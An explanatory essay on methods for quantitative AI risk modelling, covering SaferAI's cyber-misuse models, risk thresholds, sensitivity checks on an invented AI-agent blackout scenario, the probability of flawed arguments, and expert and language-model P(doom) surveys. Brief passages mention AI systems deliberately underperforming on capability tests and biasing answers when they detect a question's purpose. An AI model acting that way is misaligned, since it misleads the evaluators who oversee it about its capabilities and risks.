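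Other omissions can make the estimate too high. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed while attackers get better AI, because attackers will probably adopt it faster. SaferAI also assumes that safeguards don't limit attackers' use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, and suggests that a later version could include the probability that attackers get past them. A modeller who adds this probability should apply it only to the increase in risk. If AI would raise the annual damage from $100 million to $240 million, and attackers have a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, the expected damage is $100 million plus half of the $140 million increase, or $170 million.

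Because of these omissions, the total is not strictly a lower bound. For example, a model might estimate the damage from its scenarios at $300 million when better defences would reduce it to $100 million. If the scenarios it leaves out add another $100 million, the true total is $200 million, which is less than the supposed minimum.

The benchmarks also limit what the models can take into account. SaferAI considered 24 benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. Both consist of technical security tasks and don't test how well an AI system can deceive or persuade people. Phishing depends heavily on deception, so the phishing estimates rest on a guess about how persuasive an AI would be if it could solve certain technical problems. The models also give the same estimates for any two systems that solve every task, even if one is far more dangerous.

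Test results could understate what an AI system can do if the testers did not try hard enough or the system deliberately performed badly. Every risk model that uses those results would then produce estimates that are too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that such an error would lower the estimates for all the scenarios together. Adding more scenarios based on the same tests would therefore not correct it.

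### Starting from defences and thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026 by Krystal Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from the threshold that a regulator or developer cares about and works backward to the variables that determine whether AI has crossed it. In its example, AI crosses the threshold if it changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, judged by how easily defenders can prevent attacks and recover from them. The proposed Bayesian network includes both attackers and defenders, so a modeller can change the defences and see how the risk changes.

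The paper's case study is phishing, and it cites an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of phishing messages that an automated AI system had produced, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. The same study found that an AI model could detect about 97% of phishing messages without any false alarms. If every recipient had this protection, and the messages that got through were no more convincing than the rest, people would click on only about 1.5% of the AI's messages. If half the recipients had it, they would click on about 28%. The click rate for AI-written messages could therefore be well above or well below the 12% for ordinary ones, depending on how many people use the new defence, and a risk model that treats defences as fixed leaves this out.

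The Berkeley proposal also criticises the thresholds AI companies have set for themselves. Many use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them, and many compare a new AI model with existing ones instead of with a world without AI. If each new model raises the risk by 20%, none looks much worse than the one before, but after five models the risk is 2.5 times as high. SaferAI avoids this by using a baseline without AI. However, Jackson and colleagues expect such baselines to become harder to estimate as attackers use AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

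The phishing network is only an illustration and gives no estimate of the risk. The paper says no standard method yet exists for turning test results into the probabilities such a network needs. It recommends several checks, including one for "content validity", meaning whether the model covers the whole subject or lacks important variables. This check would soon reveal the missing defences in SaferAI's models, but it would be less helpful for finding a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

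### Searching for hazards before choosing scenarios

The three-step chain that Touzet and colleagues quote comes from a 2025 proposal by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues. According to Jackson and colleagues, the proposal has assessors search for hazards systematically instead of starting from scenarios that people already discuss. They examine aspects of an AI system under four headings: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has the means to do, and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, they consider how it might combine with others and what harm could come from the system being good or bad at something. They then trace paths from the system to possible harms, and from those harms back to the system.

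This search can find hazards that SaferAI's scheme would miss. All 560 of SaferAI's combinations start with an attacker, so none describes an accident caused by an AI system performing its task badly. SaferAI thinks its method could also work for loss of control, but the modeller would have to add the AI to the list of attackers.

The wider search also has drawbacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the resulting choice of scenarios as systematic but "potentially overwhelming". Wisakanto and colleagues place risks in bands that span orders of magnitude, which is a reasonable way to deal with so many hazards, but a regulator could not tell from these bands whether the expected damage was $400 million or $800 million.

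Even a systematic search depends on what the assessors can imagine. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past events consider only the first group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate their probability and cost. Repeating this process would gradually move catastrophes out of the unimagined group, so that underwriters could at least try to estimate their risk.

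A US terrorism insurance programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack in Atlanta, with the street corner and time of day specified. Such detail makes the losses easier to estimate, but the probability of that exact attack is practically zero. The scenario is useful for estimating risk only if it represents a larger class of attacks, and someone has to judge how likely the whole class is.

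Carpenter and colleagues argue that the writers and underwriters should be independent. This seems sensible, because people who have just invented a vivid catastrophe may find it too believable. However, the underwriters also have to read the story, and its details may mislead them, as such details misled Tversky and Kahneman's subjects. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to restrain both excessive pessimism and complacency, but whether it does will depend partly on how the underwriters respond to the stories.

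### Ranking safety measures and meeting a legal limit

A model that covers only some misuse scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk, which can show that the risk is too high but not that it is acceptable. Suppose a law prohibits the release of any AI system that would add more than $1 billion a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks. A developer models nine scenarios and gets a total of $400 million. Even if every number is right, the system could still be over the limit, because the scenarios left out could add more than $600 million. A total of $1.2 billion would be enough to show that the system is over the limit.

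The same model can still help the developer choose between safety measures, because comparing them does not require knowing the total risk. If one measure would prevent $200 million of the modelled damage and another would prevent $50 million at the same cost, the first looks better. The ranking could still be wrong if, for example, the second measure also prevented $300 million of damage in scenarios outside the model and the first prevented none. Jackson and colleagues conclude that lower bounds or rough indications may be good enough for setting priorities, but that enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

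SaferAI suggests that modellers can still use its models for thresholds if they work out how the chosen scenarios relate to the wider category of risk and adjust the limit accordingly. If the nine scenarios account for half of the added damage, $400 million from them implies a total of $800 million, which is within the limit. If they account for a third, the total is $1.2 billion, which exceeds it. The decision therefore depends on the share of damage that the scenarios cover, which nobody knows how to measure.

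The wording of the law matters too. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. SaferAI's models estimate the average damage per year, which is a different top event. An average of $100 million could mean $100 million of damage every year, or a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster. Only the second involves an event as large as the law describes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that experts find such extreme events hard to judge, and suggests estimating them separately.

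## Checks on whether an estimate survives a different choice of factors

A modeller can test whether an estimate depends on the choice of factors by changing the factors and seeing whether the estimate changes. Researchers have proposed several versions of this test, and a few others that compare the estimate with something outside the model. In the blackout model, a convenient test case, the grid company gives an AI agent control of its switches (0.5), the agent cuts off the city (0.6), and the engineers fail to restore power within a day (0.5). These probabilities multiply to 15%.

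### Changing the numbers and the steps

The simplest check is to vary the inputs. Suppose the modeller thinks the probability of the handover could be from 0.3 to 0.7, of the command from 0.2 to 0.8, and of the failure to restore power from 0.3 to 0.7. Changing one factor at a time gives overall probabilities from 5% to 21%. Setting all three to their lowest values gives 2%, and setting all three to their highest gives 39%. The command has the widest range, so the modeller should probably look for better evidence about it first. Jackson and colleagues note that a mistake in a factor does less harm if the result hardly changes when that factor changes a great deal.

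But all these totals depend on the assumption that only the company's own agent can cause the blackout. Drawing the inputs at random thousands of times, as Bates did with Carlsmith's premises, covers more combinations but keeps the same assumption.

A modeller can also merge or split steps. The last two steps of the blackout imply that a handover leads to a long blackout 30% of the time. Suppose people who have not seen the steps estimate this probability directly as 40%. The total becomes 20%, compared with 12% in the earlier version that split the middle step. The spread shows that the judgments are inconsistent, but not which version is best, because people may overestimate a merged step and underestimate a chain of likely ones. Using new people is important because Carlsmith's rewordings of his own argument agreed partly because he already knew his first answer. All the versions can also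 agree and still be wrong if they omit the same pathway.

### Direct forecasts and ways to escape

Another group can forecast the top event without seeing any steps. Suppose they put the chance of a long blackout caused by an AI agent at 25%, while multiplying the steps' probabilities gives 15%. The gap alone is hard to interpret, as was the gap between the superforecasters' two figures for Carlsmith's premises.

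The modeller can learn more by asking the group to divide its 25% by cause. The group should give the total first, because listing the causes beforehand might raise it. If the group attributes 17 points to the company's own agent and 8 to outside attackers, the two methods give nearly the same probability for the pathway in the model, and most of the gap comes from outside attackers, which the model omits. If the group attributes all 25 points to the company's agent, the disagreement is about the probabilities of the steps. This check misses any error that both groups share, such as a route to the blackout that neither has thought of.

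Dung's pairing of destruction stories with survival stories gives the modeller a range to compare with the direct forecast. The 15% is the lower end. For the upper end, the modeller lists ways in which the city could escape:

- No AI agent, whoever owns it, gets control of the switches (35%).
- If one does, it does not cut off the city (30%).
- If it does, the engineers restore power within a day (40%).

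The chance that all three fail is 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 27%. The direct forecast of 25% falls between 15% and 27%. A forecast of 35% would have meant that at least one judgment was wrong. The 27% upper limit still holds if the list leaves out a way to escape, such as power from a neighbouring grid, but not if the modeller was too optimistic about the three listed items.

### Several structures and the ranking of safety measures

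At the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants increasingly agreed that AI risk needs several models instead of one, partly because different decisions need different models. A regulator checking whether an AI system has crossed a threshold needs a model that is clear about the threshold, while someone choosing between safety measures needs one that gets the causes right.

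A collection of models, or ensemble, shows how much the results depend on the models' structure. If models with different assumptions give similar results, there is more reason to trust those results. If they disagree, comparing them shows which assumptions make the difference. Weather forecasters combine models using Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to those that have predicted better. Models of AI catastrophe have no track record, so anyone who averaged them would have to choose the weights by judgment.

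Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on which measures work best may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. The blackout shows what they mean. Consider three structures:

- The original chain.
- The chain with outside attackers, who add 5 percentage points.
- The same, except that the company's agent helps to keep attackers out. They add 2 points if the agent controls the switches and 8 if it does not.

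The city is considering a law that would halve the chance of a handover, drills that would cut the engineers' chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.4 whatever the cause, and network security that would stop all outside attackers. The table shows how many percentage points each would cut from the risk.

| | Original chain | Attackers added | Agent keeps attackers out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Total risk before any measure* | *15* | *20* | *20* |
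| Law on handovers | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Drills for engineers | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Network security | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The law comes first in every column, so if all three measures cost the same and a council can afford only one, it doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 15% or 20%. Second place differs between columns because the original chain doesn't include attackers. If the modeller had built three versions that all left attackers out, network security would have appeared useless in all three.

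### Whether the same factors stay important

Workshop participants also proposed checking whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different people supply the numbers. They mentioned Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it.

Suppose a second forecaster gives the three steps of the blackout probabilities of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.6, for a total of 31.5%. This is 16.5 points above the first modeller's 15%, and we want to know how much each step contributes to the gap. Changing the handover probability first adds 6 points, raising the total from 15% to 21%, while changing it last adds 9, raising the total from 22.5% to 31.5%. The Shapley value is a step's average contribution over all six possible orders. It comes to about 7.5 points for the handover, 5 for the command and 4 for the restoration of power. The modeller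 then repeats the calculation with other forecasters' numbers. If the handover still contributes the most, the ranking is stable.

Jackson and colleagues caution that a stable ranking shows only that a model is internally coherent, and that the model may still misrepresent the world. The ranking also depends on how the modeller divides the question. Suppose the modeller splits the handover into two factors, the probability that regulators permit it (0.67 for the first forecaster and 0.8 for the second) and the probability that the company then goes ahead (0.75 and 0.875). Both forecasters' totals stay the same, but the two new factors contribute about 4 and 3.5 points, so the command now comes first. A modeller who wants to say which factor matters most should therefore repeat the calculation after merging and splitting steps, as well as with different people's numbers.

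### Testing parts of a model against events

So far, each check has compared people's judgments with other judgments. Engineers who model floods can compare their predictions with records of past floods, but nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened and which the models are meant to help prevent.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests testing a model against smaller, more common disasters if it predicts those too. The blackout model gives short and long blackouts the same probability, 15% each over the ten years to the end of 2036. If the model applies equally to 40 similar cities and the risk is spread evenly over the years, about three of them should have had a short blackout by the end of 2031. If none had, that would be evidence against the model, because it would happen only 4% of the time if the model were right and the cities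 were independent. The result would count against the figures for the handover and the command, but it would be little help in judging the risk of long blackouts caused by attackers.

Jackson and colleagues recommend testing individual parts of a model in a similar way. In an "uplift" study, for example, researchers measure how much better novices do at a hacking task with an AI system's help. A modeller can compare the result with the figure already in the risk model before adding the result. Jackson and colleagues also want modellers to record the assumption and evidence behind every number, so that they know what to revise when a more capable AI system or a new kind of attack appears.

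### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

When a report gives a probability of catastrophe, according to Ord and colleagues, it really gives the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. To get the probability itself, a reader has to add the case in which the argument is flawed. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound)

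The first row of the table is their example. The others use invented inputs.

| Report's estimate | Chance that the argument is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.995% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |

In the first row, the correction multiplies the risk by a thousand. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. The same chance of error barely changes the risk in the second row.

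The 1 in 1,000 figure is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which estimated the risk of destroying the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far more than the risk the argument was meant to rule out. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the argument. They fixed it, and the estimated risk was still extremely small.

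Among the estimates for Carlsmith's premises, the correction matters most for Thorstad's 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind it is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%, the estimate should be about 0.05%, which is 2,500 times higher. Estimates very close to 100% should likewise be lowered to allow for error.

The formula is less useful for an estimate such as Carlsmith's 5%. An argument about AI in 2070 is much more likely to be flawed than a calculation in physics, and the last three rows show that the answer then depends on two guesses, the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is. Dung's objection to putting numbers on catch-all branches also applies, because "the argument is unsound" is such a branch. In the blackout example, a modeller who sees a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and a 25% risk if there is one, gets 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 25% =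 18%. The adjustment is reasonable, but no calculation supports the 30% or the 25%.

Ord and colleagues make the first guess easier by dividing it. An argument is sound only if its background theory is adequate, its model applies the theory adequately, and its calculations are correct:

P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model given theory) × P(calculations)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed because of a fault in the theory, since physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because they understood the physics but had left one reaction out of their model. Models of AI risk can fail in both ways. Instrumental convergence could be false, or a model could omit outside attackers. Some published calculations also contain errors, including those in the network extracted from Carlsmith's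 report.

### Agreement between models that share assumptions

A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance of error only if it could be right when the first is wrong. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using arguments of this kind. One is that any microscopic black holes would evaporate almost at once. Another applies even if they would not, because cosmic rays would make the same black holes in dense stars, and those stars have survived for a very long time. If each argument independently had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000.

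Models of AI risk are rarely independent of one another. Bates's simulation, the superforecasters' panel and the core of the MTAIR model all use Carlsmith's premises or close variants of them, so agreement among them would not show that the premises cover every route to catastrophe. If several models share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, there is at least a 20% chance that all of them are wrong, even if they have no other faults.

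The people who supply the numbers share assumptions too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs formed two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Those who thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI also tended to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the whole profession may not divide the same way. But ten experts from one cluster probably provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

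Even with two experts, the combined estimate can depend heavily on whether they have separate evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of two experts who put the risk at 15% and 20%. If they have separate evidence and no other information favours either outcome, the combined risk is 4.2%, lower than either figure, because each expert has supplied a separate reason to think catastrophe unlikely. If they have read the same articles but interpret them differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging. For two plain probabilities with equal weights, this is the geometric mean of odds, which gives 17%.

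Language models provide an extreme case. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, a question taken from a survey of AI researchers.

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
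| 241 language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5–15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0–70% |

Estimates from models released from March 2026 onwards were closer together than those from older models, but no higher. Allowing more reasoning barely changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of their ranges. More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, about 13% for a typical model at the top of the price range compared with 7% at the bottom.

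Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts, and the choices developers made in aligning them. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of cases. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the answers as 241 independent estimates of 10%. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 answers would be about as informative as averaging two independent ones. If the answers were treated as independent, the rule that turned 15% and 20% into 4.2% would turn 241 answers of 10% into a risk of practically zero, which is absurd.

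The format may have affected the estimates as well. Kauk's prompt also asked for the most likely cause of the catastrophe and described four possible causes with examples, but no ways to survive. Such a list tends to raise people's probability estimates. Asking the models again without the list would be an easy way to test whether it raised theirs.

The same problem affects risk models that use language models in place of experts, as most of SaferAI's did. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to estimate the risks of AI systems with systems of the same kind. A model that detected the purpose of the questions might even bias its answers. Human experts are scarce, so Jackson and colleagues would not exclude such estimates, but they think people should check them.

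### Choosing factors by what their answers would reveal

Most of these checks begin with a finished model, but the Forecasting Research Institute has tried a method for choosing the factors. In McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), *Conditional Trees*, the top event is that the human population falls below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for reasonably likely events that would substantially change their estimate. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it happened or did not.

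A question has a high "value of information" if its answer is likely to move the forecast a long way. The blackout again shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and considers three questions:

| Event before 2030 | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it does not | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent blacks out another city for an hour | 20% | 40% | 15% | 8 points |
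| An AI system passes a famous conversation test | 50% | 21% | 19% | 1 point |
| An AI agent blacks out a whole continent | 0.1% | 90% | 19.9% | 0.1 points |

The continental blackout would be shocking, but it is so unlikely that the forecaster would learn almost nothing by waiting for it. The first question is the best one to include in a model or to watch.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, while the best of the popular questions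 scored 0.28%. So even the most useful question would, on average, leave most of the forecasters' uncertainty in place.

The method can catch a factor that modellers include out of habit even though its answer would change nobody's mind, but it can't find an event that none of the people interviewed has thought of. The choice of people also affects the choice of factors. The experts, who were very worried about AI, found questions about alignment more informative than the sceptical superforecasters did. The scores are rough because they rely on eight forecasters making quick judgments about remote events.

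Its most valuable result may come in 2030, when the first questions resolve and the researchers could check whether the forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. That would test Yudkowsky's claim that imagining a surprise changes people's beliefs less than the surprise itself does.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no estimate of existential risk from AI is good enough for public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

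Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI closely enough for forecasters to estimate the risk from past cases, as car insurers do. Forecasters can calculate the risk from asteroids because physicists understand impacts and can extrapolate from thousands of small ones, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

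They also doubt that a good record on other questions can show whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%. To have a 95% chance of the first scoring better, a judge would need to compare about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A habit of rating one-in-a-million risks at 1% would therefore go unnoticed. This is a strong argument against trusting the difference between 1% and 0.0001%, but a weaker one against trusting the difference between 5% and 40%, since a forecaster who confused those would soon score worse on ordinary questions.

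Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by forbidding companies to release AI models openly, must give reasons the public can examine. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and do not object to research on existential risk. They say governments should prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

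One reply is that governments have to choose anyway, because doing nothing is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Risk managers often have only imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgment. Another reply is that arguments against restricting AI are uncertain too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk is high. Words such as "negligible" are estimates too, and a number at least lets other people see how far they disagree.

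Using an explicit model partly addresses the objection about reasons, because the public can inspect and dispute its factors, but it doesn't make the inputs more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. That chance is a term in Ord and colleagues' formula, and it has to be set by judgment.

In practice, a change in the estimate matters mainly if it changes the decision. Suppose a long blackout would cost the city $1 billion, and for $20 million it can buy backup equipment that halves the risk. The equipment is worth buying if the risk is above 4%. The different versions of the blackout model gave between 12% and 27%, so the city can buy it without deciding which version is right. Only the test with all three inputs at their lowest gave a risk too low to justify the purchase, at 2%.

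The existential risk estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers vary so widely that many expensive measures would be worthwhile at the high end of the range and wasteful at the low end. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule avoids this problem by favouring measures that help in either case. But the risk may be substantial, and the rule gives no support to expensive measures that are useful only if it is.

### Representing uncertainty without a single probability

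Carpenter and colleagues think probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes, as with the most advanced AI. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes keeping the numbers but separating what the evidence supports from what nobody knows.

The proposal uses two quantities from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides may all have stars too. If you assume that the unseen sides have the same proportion of stars as the sides you have seen, the probability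 is 1/3.

For AI risk, Lohn would have each expert divide a total of 1 into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Two experts who both say 25% may mean very different things:

| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

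The first claims to know the odds, while the second has almost no evidence either way. A single probability does not show this difference, and neither does a risk model that records only one figure for each factor. Lohn therefore suggests that officials keep asking for the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

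When an analyst combines several experts' answers, the result again depends on how the model is structured. Lohn's two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the analyst treats the rest of each answer as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the analyst treats the rest as evidence against catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other, and the result depends on how the analyst handles the contradiction. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales what is left, which gives 4% for both Belief and Plausibility. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that no rule is always right and that some produce paradoxes. Experts may also be worse at these questions than at giving probabilities, because they have had less practice.

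Suppose the modeller in the blackout example reports a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 50%. The backup equipment pays for itself at any risk above 4%, so the Belief alone is enough to justify it. A more expensive measure that is worthwhile only above 30% is harder to decide on, because 30% lies between the two figures. The city would have to choose how much weight to give to its own ignorance, or pay someone to reduce it.
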